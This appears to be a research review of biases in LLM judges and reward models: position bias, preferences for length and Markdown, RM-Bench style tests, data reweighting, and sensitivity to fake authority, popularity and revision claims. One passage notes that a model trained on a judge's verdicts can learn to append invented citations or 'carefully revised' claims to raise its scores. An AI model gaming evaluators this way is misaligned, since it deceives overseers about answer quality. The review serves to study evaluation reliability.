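Moving the correct answer from one position to the other changed a judge's accuracy by up to 14 percentage points. Each task had at least 840 pairs, so a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. A judge can therefore show position bias even when one answer is objectively correct, if it has trouble recognising that answer.

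Gemini 2.5 Pro was both the most accurate judge and the least affected by order. Its underlying position bias may still be as strong as other judges', because two judges with the same β will show different gaps if one is better at detecting mistakes.

Position bias can lower a judge's accuracy more when it must choose among several programs than when it compares two. AceReason-Nemotron-14B and Qwen3-14B were about equally accurate on single pairs in code generation, at 72.9% and 72.4%. Jiang and colleagues then had each judge compare five programs that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for each problem, and counted a success only if the judge preferred a correct program to every faulty one. AceReason succeeded 29.9% of the time and Qwen3-14B 37.2%. The researchers think AceReason's position bias is the likely reason for its lower success rate.

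Accuracy also depended on which model had written the code. When twelve of the judges saw only the code, they averaged 79.5% on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 69.3% on those by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 62.1% on those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gaps between judges changed too. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, beat RM-R1 32B by 15 points on Claude's programs but by only 2 on Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

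Jiang and colleagues suspect that judges respond to coding style or formatting as well as correctness. Comments cannot be the main reason, because removing them left the averages at 79.2%, 67.8% and 60.8%. The problems may explain some of the difference. The benchmark keeps a problem for a given language model only if that model wrote both a correct and a faulty program for it, so the three sets of problems differ. A stronger language model's errors may also be subtler. If so, the model with θ and β predicts that order matters more on Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs.

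### Position bias in summaries

Zhang and colleagues tested three judges on pairs of news summaries from a set of 1,000. The judges could declare a tie. The table shows the number of pairs on which each judge's verdict changed when the order of the two summaries changed.

| Judge | Leans first | Leans second | Tie in one order only | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 113 | −2.35 |
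| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 29 | −0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 36 | −0.11 |

For two equally good summaries, these values of β imply that Haiku picks the second over the first at odds of about 110 to 1. The odds are about 3 to 1 for GPT-4o-mini and about 5 to 4 for DeepSeek, though DeepSeek's estimate is also compatible with no preference for either position. The counts are more reliable than the estimates. When Zhang and colleagues tested their method on an artificial judge with a β of 2.0, the method estimated it at 1.40.

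All three judges compared summaries from the same collection, so the material is unlikely to explain such large differences between them. It is harder to tell whether summaries produce more position bias than code, because Zhang and colleagues told the judges to reply with a single letter, whereas the general-purpose judges in CodeJudgeBench worked out a solution first. Haiku might show less position bias if it could reason before answering. Not all recent models are as biased as Haiku. Lukassen and colleagues found that order had little effect on language-model judges from 2026.

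### Does the direction belong to the judge or to the task?

Early judges mostly favoured the first answer. When Zheng and colleagues tested judges on pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 favoured the first answer in 30% of pairs and the second in 5%, while Claude-v1 favoured the first in 75% and the second in none. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports a preference for the first answer in a model trained specifically to judge. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) still describes position bias as a preference for earlier answers. Yet Claude 3.7, RM-R1 32B, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 favour later answers, as do some reasoning models.

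Shi and colleagues conclude that the direction of this preference is volatile even within one judge. One of their examples is GPT-4, which had a net lean of 2 points toward the second answer on MT-Bench and 13 points toward the first on DevBench, but a 2-point lean barely indicates a direction. Of the 21 judges with usable results on both benchmarks, seven favored opposite positions on the two, and all seven had a net lean of 7 points or less on at least one benchmark.

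Five judges had a net lean of at least 10 points on both MT-Bench and DevBench, and each leaned the same way on both. Claude 3 Opus, Sonnet and Haiku favoured the second answer, while GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B favoured the first. The size of the lean was much less consistent. Claude 3 Haiku's net lean rose from 18 points on MT-Bench to 75 on DevBench, and Llama 4 Scout's rose from 5 to 88. The direction of a strong lean therefore seems to depend on the judge, while its size depends heavily on the task.

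However, some of the change in size may come from the instructions. Only one of the two benchmarks allowed ties, and a judge that cannot declare a tie has to choose an answer even when it finds no difference. Shi and colleagues contradict themselves about which benchmark allowed ties.

Changing the prompt can also reverse the direction of the bias. With the standard prompt, GPT-3.5 favored the first answer in 50% of Zheng and colleagues' pairs of similar answers and the second in 1%. After they added three examples of good judgments, it favored the first in 16% and the second in 29%. Claude-v1's bias also reversed when they renamed the two assistants in the prompt. It had favored the first answer in 75% of pairs, but after the change it favored the first in 11% and the second in 29%, so part of its apparent position bias had been a preference for the name "Assistant A".

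It is therefore safer to attribute the direction of the preference to a judge with a particular prompt than to the judge alone. Qwen3-32B's preference also changes direction between code generation and code repair, which is another reason not to use one figure for all tasks. Zhang and colleagues give each judge a single β, but they say their method best suits fairly homogeneous tasks.

### What judging in both orders can and cannot fix

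The usual remedy is to judge every pair twice, once in each order. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the same answer wins both times, and otherwise call the pair a tie. They also suggest assigning the order at random, which requires only one judgment per pair and works over a large number of pairs. With either method, neither model benefits on average from the position of its answers.

Judging the same two answers in both orders also lets researchers separate the effect of quality from the effect of position. Suppose a judge prefers answer A by odds of 9 to 1 when A comes first. That result alone doesn't show whether A is much better or the judge strongly favours first place. If the odds are even after the swap, quality and position must each contribute odds of 3 to 1, because they multiply to 9 in one order and cancel in the other. Judges usually return a verdict without odds, so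 researchers need many pairs to estimate the two effects.

Swapping the order stops a judge with a strong lean from favouring either model, but it does not restore the accuracy lost to the lean. Consider a judge that would pick the better answer 88% of the time if it had no lean (θ = 1). With Haiku's β of −2.35, it would pick the better answer more than 99% of the time when that answer comes second, but only 6% of the time when it comes first. Its average accuracy would be 53%, barely better than chance. The stricter rule avoids most of the errors by turning almost every pair into a tie. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Haiku gave the same verdict in both orders on only 92 of the 1,000 pairs.

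Agreement between the two orders doesn't prove that a judge can identify the correct answer, since even random guesses would agree half the time. In CodeJudgeBench, Prometheus-14B and Skywork-Critic-70B, two models trained for judging, were right on about 49% of the test-writing pairs, which is close to chance. These figures average both orders, so a net preference for one position doesn't explain the low accuracy.

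With more than two answers, the procedure requires more runs of the judge and leaves fewer usable verdicts. When Shi and colleagues asked judges to pick the best of three answers, they rotated the answers so that each appeared once in every position. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o's consistency fell from 76% with pairs to 68% with three answers, and GPT-3.5's fell from 70% to 34%.

Scoring each answer separately avoids position bias but is less accurate than judging the answers together. When Jiang and colleagues had judges score programs from 1 to 5, about half the pairs tied. QwQ-32B scored the correct program higher in 46% of pairs, the faulty one higher in 7%, and both the same in 47%. With ties broken by coin toss, it would be right about 69% of the time, compared with 77% when it judged both programs together.

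## Preference for longer or more formatted answers

Length bias is a preference for longer or shorter answers when their substance is equal, though most studies look only for a preference for longer ones. Formatting bias is a preference for headings, bullet points and bold type over plain prose with the same content. Chatbots usually produce this formatting in Markdown, a notation that marks headings with hash signs and bold type with asterisks.

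Longer answers are often better. Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg, and the short answer is "seven minutes". A longer answer that says to add a minute for eggs straight from the fridge is more informative, but one that adds only that timing is important is padded. A judge shows length bias if it prefers the padded answer to the short one, but not if it prefers the answer with the advice about the fridge.

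### When content grows with length

A study overstates length bias if its longer answers are also more informative. In the model with g and b, a judge with no length bias will pick the longer answer 84% of the time if the longer answers are better by one standard deviation of the judge's random error. A researcher who assumes that the answers are equally good will mistake this for a strong length bias.

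Soumik (2026), whose paper has the same title as Shi and colleagues' *Judging the Judges*, used two sets of answer pairs to separate length from content. For 50 expansion pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash lengthened a short answer without adding facts, from an average of 64 words to 178. For 25 truncation pairs, Soumik cut a full answer to about 40% of its length, so the longer version was more complete.

For the expansion pairs, the table gives each judge's net preference for the longer answer, which is the share of verdicts favoring it minus the share favoring the shorter one. Soumik measured this with a plain prompt, a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, and a combined prompt described below. The last column shows how often each judge, given the plain prompt, chose the complete answer in the truncation pairs.

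| Judge | Plain prompt | Reasoning | Combined | Chose complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

GPT-4o chose the longer answer in 96% of the truncation pairs, which alone would suggest an extreme length bias, but it showed almost no such bias in the expansion pairs.

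Llama and the two Gemini models prefer longer answers even when the extra length is padding, but they do so more often when it carries information. Soumik's conclusion that they favor length regardless of content is therefore too strong. A net preference of 0.44 means that Llama chose the longer answer in at most 72% of the padded expansion pairs, compared with 88% when the extra length was informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from at most 70% to 100%.

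Claude's preference for concision is also less certain than it looks. A score of −0.12 on 50 pairs is a net difference of six verdicts, which could easily be chance unless Claude judged most of the other pairs to be ties. The pairs are also flawed, because in 16 of them the supposed expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length, but their longer answers are not padded copies of the shorter ones.

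### Markdown and the subject of the question

The same five judges showed a stronger and more uniform preference for Markdown. Soumik gave them 50 answers, each in Markdown and in plain prose, and showed each pair in both orders. The questions came from five subjects, so this is one of the few tests that compare subjects using the same judges, alteration and measure. A score of +1 means the judge always chose Markdown.

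| Subject | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +1.00 | +1.00 | +0.95 | +0.25 | +0.35 |
| Factual questions | +0.90 | +1.00 | +0.80 | +0.70 | +0.40 |
| Code | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.85 | +0.40 | −0.15 |
| Following instructions | +0.80 | +0.50 | +0.60 | +0.55 | +0.35 |
| Creative writing | +0.25 | 0.00 | +0.40 | +0.10 | −0.45 |

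Every judge's score was lowest in creative writing. Each score is based on only ten questions, but the difference between creative writing and factual questions is at least 0.40 for all five judges.

Some of this may be good judgment, since headings and code blocks can make a technical answer easier to read, while bullet points rarely improve a story. To check, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions of 30 answers. They picked Markdown 57% of the time and agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs. On the same pairs, GPT-4o picked Markdown about as often as they did (53%), but the other four judges picked it more often (73% to 97%). Two people are too few to show how much readers value formatting in each subject.

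### Which corrections worked

Asking judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict reduced the preference for Markdown, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. But four of the five judges moved toward longer answers, with GPT-4o going from neutral to clearly preferring them. Soumik suggests that a more elaborate prompt may make the longer answer seem more thorough.

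Under the combined prompt, the judge gives its reasoning and scores the answers on five criteria. Soumik ran the prompt with the answers in both orders and counted a disagreement between the two verdicts as a tie. On 400 pairs from MT-Bench, this raised agreement with human voters from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude, from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 65.0% to 69.5% for Llama. Agreement changed by less than a point for the other two judges. Claude's preference for Markdown rose slightly under the same prompt, to 0.73, so a weaker preference cannot explain its higher agreement.

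The benefit did not carry over to LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. The combined prompt cut Llama's accuracy there from 66.5% to 53.5%. Judging in both orders, without the other changes, lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 11 points, because it can produce ties, which are always errors when one answer is clearly better. Reasoning alone raised Claude's accuracy on LLMBar from 74.0% to 87.0%.

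### How RM-Bench tests style against correctness

RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, pairs right answers with wrong ones and varies the style of both. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-BENCH*, built the pairs differently in each subject:

- In chat (129 prompts), GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and a version with factual errors, and people checked both.
- In mathematics (529) and code (228), GPT-4o answered each problem several times. Known solutions or unit tests then identified a right and a wrong answer.
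- In safety (441), 284 prompts are harmful and the right answer is a refusal. The other 157 only sound harmful, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game, and there the refusal is the wrong answer.

GPT-4o's answers were usually detailed and full of Markdown. Liu and colleagues had it remove the formatting to make a plain version, then summarize that to make a concise one. With three styles of the right answer and three of the wrong one, each prompt gives nine pairings:

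| Right answer | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed, with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A model's easy, normal and hard scores are each its average accuracy over the three pairings with that label. A preference for length or formatting leads to the right answer in easy pairings and the wrong one in hard pairings.

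One extra clause can lead a reward model to score a wrong answer above a correct one. One model gave 4.48 points to a sentence that correctly describes Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" replaced by "entanglement". Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the wrong sentence's score to 4.66.

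The gap between easy and hard scores does not measure length bias alone, because the concise answers are summaries and contain less information. The amount of extra text also varies by subject. Right answers in chat average 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) when concise and 351 when detailed, while those in code average 503 and 628. A hard pair in chat may therefore compare a correct one-sentence summary with several paragraphs that contain a mistake. The Markdown and plain versions differ in length as well as formatting. Among right answers in safety, the Markdown version is more than twice as long.

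### RM-Bench scores from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, the best of nearly 40 reward models was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, with an average accuracy of 70.1%. On hard pairs, its accuracy was 46.6%, below the 50% expected by chance. It was weakest in mathematics and code, where its accuracy on hard pairs was 28.4% and 30.7%, respectively.

Most of the later results come from generative reward models, which write an evaluation of both answers before choosing one. The 2024 Skywork model is a scalar reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score without writing an evaluation. Both kinds are trained to assess answers, unlike prompted judges, which are general-purpose models instructed to judge. The table combines results from *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

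| Model | Kind | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 |
| BR-RM-Qwen-8B | Generative | 76.4 | 94.1 | 77.0 | 92.7 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-32B | Generative | 75.3 | 80.2 | 66.8 | 93.9 |
| JudgeLRM-Qwen3-8B | Generative | 54.2 | 86.4 | 65.5 | 91.3 |
| STEP-GRM-Qwen3-8B | Generative | 71.2 | 73.4 | 64.2 | 93.9 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 67.2 | 67.5 | 63.6 | 91.7 |
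| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompted | 62.5 | 62.6 | 54.4 | 64.4 |

Mathematics has gone from one of the weakest subjects to the strongest for BR-RM, while chat has improved much less. JudgeLRM scores 86.4% in mathematics but barely better than chance in chat. Size does not explain BR-RM's lead, since it has 8 billion parameters and a 32-billion-parameter model in *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) scores 80.0% in mathematics. The prompted judges in the table date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to the general-purpose models of 2026.

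Scores on hard pairs have also risen, to 76.1% for BR-RM. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M, a scalar model trained with a set of 40 million preference pairs, does better still. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) lists its scores as 97.6% on easy pairs and 93.5% on hard ones.

A reward model may score higher on hard pairs because it is less attracted to style or because it is better at spotting errors. Estimating g and b can separate these explanations. If a richer style adds b to an answer's apparent quality, accuracy is Φ(g + b) on easy pairs and Φ(g − b) on hard ones. The 2024 Skywork model's scores then give g = 0.57 and b = 0.66, BR-RM's give g = 1.05 and b = 0.34, and the newer Skywork model's give g = 1.75 and b = 0.23. These estimates are rough and pool all four subjects, but they suggest that reward models have become better at spotting errors and less attracted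 to style.

### Debiasing by reweighting the training data

Reward models learn some of their preference for longer answers from their training data. In open collections of preference pairs, the longer answer is preferred 56% to 63% of the time, and reward models amplify this tendency. Wang, Donoway and Murfet tried to correct it by changing how much each existing pair counts in training.

They first trained a reward model, based on Google's Gemma 2 9B, on about 75,000 preference pairs. They then estimated each pair's susceptibility, which is how much the model's errors on RM-Bench would change if that pair counted for more, by sampling many slightly different versions of the trained model. If the versions that fit a training pair well also tend to do well on RM-Bench's hard pairs, then giving that training pair more weight should improve the model's score on the hard pairs. The susceptibility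 is −Cov(φ, ℓ − L), where φ is the loss (a measure of error) on a part of RM-Bench, ℓ is the loss on the training pair and L is the average training loss.

They used these estimates to calculate a weight for every pair, which should raise the loss on easy pairs and lower it on hard ones, and then retrained the model. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs they swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

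The overall hard score rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while average accuracy fell slightly, from 66.9% to 66.4%. The table splits safety into prompts the model should refuse and prompts it should answer. The last column shows b, calculated from the easy and hard scores.

| Category | Easy | Normal | Hard | Advantage of richer style (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 → 65.5 | 73.2 → 74.3 | 29.9 → 65.9 | 0.92 → 0.00 |
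| Mathematics | 88.7 → 77.3 | 60.6 → 58.4 | 21.4 → 35.2 | 1.00 → 0.56 |
| Code | 73.0 → 73.2 | 52.2 → 52.9 | 29.1 → 29.4 | 0.58 → 0.58 |
| Safety, should refuse | 99.1 → 92.8 | 98.6 → 99.4 | 96.9 → 99.8 | 0.25 → −0.71 |
| Safety, should answer | 96.3 → 52.2 | 92.2 → 75.4 | 74.9 → 89.1 | 0.56 → −0.59 |

A model that stops relying on style will do worse where style favored the right answer, so a lower easy score is not necessarily a problem. The normal scores are a better measure of harm. They hardly changed in chat and code and fell slightly in mathematics, but fell by 17 points on prompts that the model should answer. A helpful answer is usually longer than a refusal, so a model that has learned to count length against an answer will often choose the refusal.

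Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced much of this damage to 2,112 training pairs in which the preferred answer was a full response and the rejected one was a refusal at most half as long. The reweighting had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole collection. When the researchers restored these weights to 1 and retrained, the easy score on prompts that should be answered fell by 13 points instead of 44, and the overall gain on hard pairs remained.

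They also tried a separate target for each of the five categories. This almost eliminated the damage on prompts that should be answered and raised the hard score in mathematics by 23 points. But the overall gain on hard pairs was smaller, at 10 points, and accuracy on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell by 4.3 points instead of 1.4. The separate benchmark matters because the researchers used RM-Bench both to set the weights and to measure the result, although they also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their targets.

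### A trait of the judge, the setting or both?

Length bias also occurs outside chat. Of the 36 reward models for which Liu and colleagues report detailed scores, 32 did better on easy pairs than on hard ones in chat, and 29 did so in mathematics. The preference for richer styles is therefore common in both subjects, at least among reward models from 2024.

The same model can behave differently in chat and mathematics. In chat, InternLM2-20B-Reward was right on 92% of easy pairs and 24% of hard pairs. In mathematics, it was right on 65% and 67%, so style made almost no difference. SteerLM-70B favored the plainer answer in chat and the richer one in mathematics. In all, five of the 36 models preferred plainer answers in one subject and richer answers in the other. The difference in length between styles is smaller in mathematics, which could explain a weaker preference there but not a reversed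 one.

The reweighting experiment gives further reason to doubt that a model applies a single preference for length everywhere. Reweighting removed the advantage of richer answers in chat but left it intact in code. The code result may partly reflect formatting or the information lost in summaries, but a single preference should have weakened in both. The effect of the correction also varied by model. The weights calculated for Gemma 2 9B raised the hard score by 16.0 points in Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 in Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 in Llama 3.1 8B.

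Differences between prompted judges are at least as large. In 2023, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 almost always favored padded lists while GPT-4 rarely did, and Soumik found a similar split among newer judges. Studies of safety judging find almost no length bias, while judges accept padding in both Hindi and English. A preference for length is therefore common among judges but not universal, and testing one judge on chat does not show how another will treat length, or how the same judge will treat it in mathematics or code. The preference for Markdown is more widespread among the prompted judges that Soumik tested, and it is strongest for factual and technical answers rather than creative writing.

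## Sensitivity to claims of authority, popularity and origin

A judge sometimes reads a claim about an answer along with the answer. An authority cue cites a source, such as a textbook. A popularity cue reports other people's opinions, for example that 90% of reviewers preferred the answer. An origin cue names the writer, such as GPT-4, and a revision cue describes the answer as edited or improved. The researchers made up these claims for the experiments below.

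Unlike an answer's position, a claim of authority, popularity or origin would be useful evidence if it were true. If most competent reviewers had approved an answer, a judge that could not check the answer would have good reason to score it higher. The experiments therefore test how far a judge relies on claims it cannot verify. A judge that can work out the right answer doesn't need these claims, so they should matter most where the judge is least able to check the answer.

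### Claims in the answer and claims in the instructions

Ye and colleagues included all four cues in CALM in 2024, but put them in different places. To test authority, they had a language model insert an invented citation into one of the answers. In their example, the false statement that 3.11 is greater than 3.8 comes with a page reference to a nonexistent book on comparing decimals. To test popularity, they left both answers unchanged and told the judge in its instructions that 90% of people believed one of them was better. To test revision, they had the judge score answers one at a time. In an illustrative case, a draft gets 6 points and the improved version gets 7, but bias raises the improved version's score to 8 if the judge also sees the draft and knows about the revision.

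A claim in the judge's instructions is more credible than one in an answer, because the instructions appear to come from the person running the evaluation, while the answer's writer benefits from a good mark. A model trained on the judge's verdicts can learn to end every answer with an invented reference or a statement that it has revised the text carefully, but it cannot edit the instructions. False or irrelevant claims are more likely to enter the instructions through software that passes on the name of the model or the votes of earlier reviewers.

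CALM could not show whether these cues work the same way in different subjects. Ye and colleagues tested citations and popularity on 150 pairs of answers from preference datasets, which included roleplay and Python programming, and tested model names on 439 pairs from the same datasets. They used their mathematics and science questions to test the effects of length, faulty reasoning and tone instead.

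### How notes and labels change a score

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven cues on 4,500 answers, 500 from each of nine question-answering benchmarks. Seven judges scored every answer from 1 to 10 without a cue, with a favorable version of each cue and with an unfavorable version. All the cues were part of the text the judges scored. The table shows how the cues changed Llama-3.1-8B's average score, which was 5.84 without a cue.

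| Cue | Favorable version | Change | Unfavorable version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | "GPT-4:" before the answer | +0.01 | "GPT-2:" before the answer | −0.38 |
| Popularity | 96% of reviewers rated it highly | −0.46 | 19% of reviewers rated it highly | −1.56 |
| Authority | Invented reference | +0.02 | Marks and a note saying that sources are missing | −0.79 |
| Revision | "Carefully revised" | +0.77 | Raw AI output that nobody has reviewed | −0.57 |
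| Author's identity | LGBTQ+ advocate | −0.19 | Known extremist | −0.94 |
| Tone | Scholarly vocabulary | +0.17 | Gloomy and sarcastic | −0.07 |
| Length | A few added phrases | +0.16 | Shortened | −0.60 |

Popularity had the strangest effect, because even a reviewer note reporting 96% approval lowered the score, whereas a judge that simply deferred to the majority would have raised it. If the presence of a note and what it reports have separate effects, the two figures imply that any such note lowers the score by about 1 point, and that reported approval raises it, or disapproval lowers it, by about 0.55.

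The invented reference made almost no difference on average. Citations can also count against an answer, as they did with the typed decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested and do with some safety judges. Of the favorable cues, only the claim of revision raised Llama's scores by much.

Unfavorable cues generally lowered scores more than favorable cues raised them. This was true of all seven judges, with average penalties ranging from 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest average gain from favorable cues, 0.24 points, but that average excludes popularity and the author's identity, whose favorable versions lowered scores. With all seven cues included, Llama's average gain is 0.07.

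One possible explanation is that the scores had no room to rise. Xu and colleagues guarded against this by telling the judges that only exceptional answers deserve 7 or more, which kept the average near 5.5. When they gave GPT-4.1 a more lenient prompt, its average score without a cue rose to 8.46, and its average penalty for unfavorable cues rose from 0.36 points to 0.75. Asking it to reason before scoring changed little, with penalties of 0.35 under the strict prompt and 0.86 under the lenient one. The prompt's wording roughly doubled the measured bias of a single judge, which is a reason not to compare bias sizes between studies that used different prompts.

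To test whether people react the same way, Xu and colleagues had graduate students compare the original and altered versions of 250 answers for each of four cues, including popularity, authority and revision. The average overall ratings were between 2.96 and 2.99, on a scale where 3 means equal quality. Xu and colleagues conclude that the judges overreact to the notes. But the students saw both versions and could tell that only a note had changed, whereas the judge saw one version at a time. A person who saw only an answer with a note about poor reviews might also rate it lower.

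The judges may also have had little information besides the answer and the reviewer note. Xu and colleagues describe the judge's input as a question and an answer, but their printed prompt templates have a place only for the answer. A judge that isn't given the question can check much less for itself, so a reviewer note is more informative to it.

### Differences between subjects

Xu and colleagues break down the changes in score by benchmark for Llama-3.1-8B. Because the judge, the cues and the measure stay the same, this is one of the cleaner comparisons between subjects.

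| Benchmark | "GPT-2" label | Low approval | High approval | Missing sources | "Carefully revised" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math word problems) | −0.22 | −1.21 | −0.18 | −0.41 | +0.41 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | −0.51 | −1.45 | −0.71 | −0.98 | +0.92 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −0.28 | −1.04 | −0.32 | −1.03 | +0.55 |
| CommonsenseQA | −0.55 | −2.46 | −0.78 | −0.42 | +0.62 |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | −0.31 | −1.03 | −0.21 | −1.25 | +1.08 |
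| GPQA (graduate-level science) | −0.49 | −1.38 | −0.66 | −1.18 | +1.15 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | −0.46 | −2.13 | −0.42 | −0.46 | +0.79 |
| SocialMaze (social reasoning) | −0.18 | −1.55 | −0.39 | −0.32 | +0.74 |
| BBQ (social stereotypes) | −0.42 | −1.75 | −0.43 | −1.05 | +0.74 |

Each of these cues shifts scores in the same direction on all nine benchmarks. The "GPT-2" label lowers scores by 0.18 to 0.55 points. The "GPT-4" label, which the table omits, never changes a score by more than 0.13 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero given a standard error of about 0.07 per figure.

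The size of the effect varies much more, and the pattern depends on the cue. Low approval causes the largest drops on CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge. Xu and colleagues describe these as reasoning benchmarks and suggest that a reported consensus overrides the judge's own check of the reasoning. Their explanation doesn't fit GSM8K, which consists of multi-step arithmetic problems. The drop there is 1.21 points, which is below the nine-benchmark average of 1.56 and smaller than the drops on MMLU and GPQA.

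Missing sources lower scores most in medicine, graduate-level science, general knowledge and common misconceptions, where an answer may depend on facts the judge would have to look up. They lower scores by less than half a point in arithmetic, common sense and school science. This is partly sensible, since a medical claim needs a source more than a calculation does. BBQ is an exception, with a drop of 1.05 points even though it tests reasoning about people in short scenarios. The author's identity matters most on the two social benchmarks. Attributing the answer to an extremist lowers its score by 2.03 points on BBQ and 1.86 on SocialMaze, but by 0.55 to 0.77 on the other seven benchmarks.

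Averaged over all seven unfavorable cues, the loss is smallest on GSM8K, at 0.45 points, and largest on BBQ, at 0.93. But in BiasScope, the same Llama-3.1-8B had its largest rise in error in mathematics. The two studies used the same judge but differed in almost everything else. Lai and colleagues rewrote wrong answers and asked which of two answers was better, while Xu and colleagues mostly attached notes to single answers and asked for a score. GSM8K problems are also elementary, so Llama may often have been able to recognize a correct solution regardless of the note. Mathematics does not seem in itself to make a judge more or less biased.

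### What happens inside the judge

Xu and colleagues also looked for a common cause in the judge's internal calculations. Each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers represents the prompt as lists of 4,096 numbers, called hidden states. The researchers recorded the last hidden state in every layer just before the judge gave its score. For pairs in which a cue had changed the score by at least two points, they then subtracted the state without the cue from the state with it.

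Each of these differences is a vector in a 4,096-dimensional space. For each of five cues, just five directions accounted for at least 83% of the variation between the vectors. If a cue had affected every answer in an unrelated way, the variation would have been spread across many more directions. Vectors for different cues became easier to tell apart in the deeper layers.

To test whether these directions affect the score, Xu and colleagues used a method called steering. They took an answer without a cue, added the direction for a particular cue to the judge's hidden state in one layer, and let the judge finish its calculation. As controls, they repeated the test with directions from other cues and with random directions, keeping the size of the change the same. The table shows how far each intervention moved the distribution of scores, in points.

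| Cue | Its own direction | Directions of other cues | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low approval | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Extremist author | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Missing sources | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Unreviewed AI output | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Random directions had only a small effect, so the judge wasn't merely reacting to any disturbance. Steering moved the scores about twice as far as the written notes did because the researchers searched for the strongest change that still gave valid scores and kept the ranking of answers reasonably intact. The result shows that these directions can control the score but, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, not that a written note normally acts through them.

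Subtracting the direction from the state of an answer with a cue moved the scores back toward their original values. On answers that the researchers had not used to find the direction, this removed 45% to 54% of the shift for the three cues they tested. Asking a language model to rewrite the answer in neutral terms removed only 9% to 15%. Deleting the note would remove the whole shift, but someone using a judge may not know which parts of the text to delete. Subtracting the direction requires access to the model's internal states, which companies such as OpenAI don't give to users.

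The same directions can help predict when a cue will lower a score. Xu and colleagues trained a simple predictor on six of the benchmarks to tell whether the score would fall by at least one point, using only how far the hidden states lay along those directions. On the other three benchmarks, SocialMaze, BBQ and GPQA, the predictor had an AUC of 0.82. AUC is the probability that a predictor assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case with such a drop than to one without, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o-mini, which estimated the risk of a lower score from the text, had an AUC of about 0.62.

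That comparison favors the predictor, which had learned from thousands of examples, while GPT-4o-mini had none. The predictor had also seen all seven cues before, though not the benchmarks. A low-approval note lowers scores by 1.56 points on average and a gloomy tone by only 0.07, so recognizing the cue would be enough to predict much of the result. A text classifier trained on the same examples would be a fairer baseline, and a test with an unfamiliar cue would better show whether the method generalizes.

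The steering results suggest that the cues partly share a common cause. A direction taken from another cue had about 40% to 45% of the effect of the cue's own direction, far more than a random one. But the shared part may be only a direction for low scores. Xu and colleagues computed these directions from pairs in which the score had changed by at least two points, so the directions for unfavorable cues would include whatever normally accompanies a lower score, even a deserved one. They reply that if the directions captured only low scores, one cue's direction would work as well as another's. Since it doesn't, each direction must contain something specific to its cue, but what the directions share is still unclear. Comparing them with a direction taken from answers that really are worse would help to settle this.

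The claim of revision raised scores while the claim of high approval lowered them, so a general tendency to accept flattering claims cannot be the common cause. The evidence from hidden states also covers only short answers to questions, not code, open-ended chat or refusals. A direction that transfers from medical questions to social reasoning may not transfer to a comparison between two programs.

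### Claims about code

Zhao and colleagues tested similar claims on the answer pairs in CodeJudgeBench. For instance, they told the judge that assistant A's answer was a refined revision "edited for clarity and correctness" and that B's was an unrefined draft. The claim always favored the answer shown first, and every pair appeared in both orders, so the claim favored the right answer in one order and the wrong answer in the other.

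Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's accuracy in code generation rose from 61.0% to 86.9% when the claim of revision was attached to the correct program, and fell from 44.3% to 16.8% when it was attached to the incorrect one. The average over both orders hardly changed, from 52.6% to 51.9%. The claim made the judge choose the first answer more often but did not make it better at finding the mistake.

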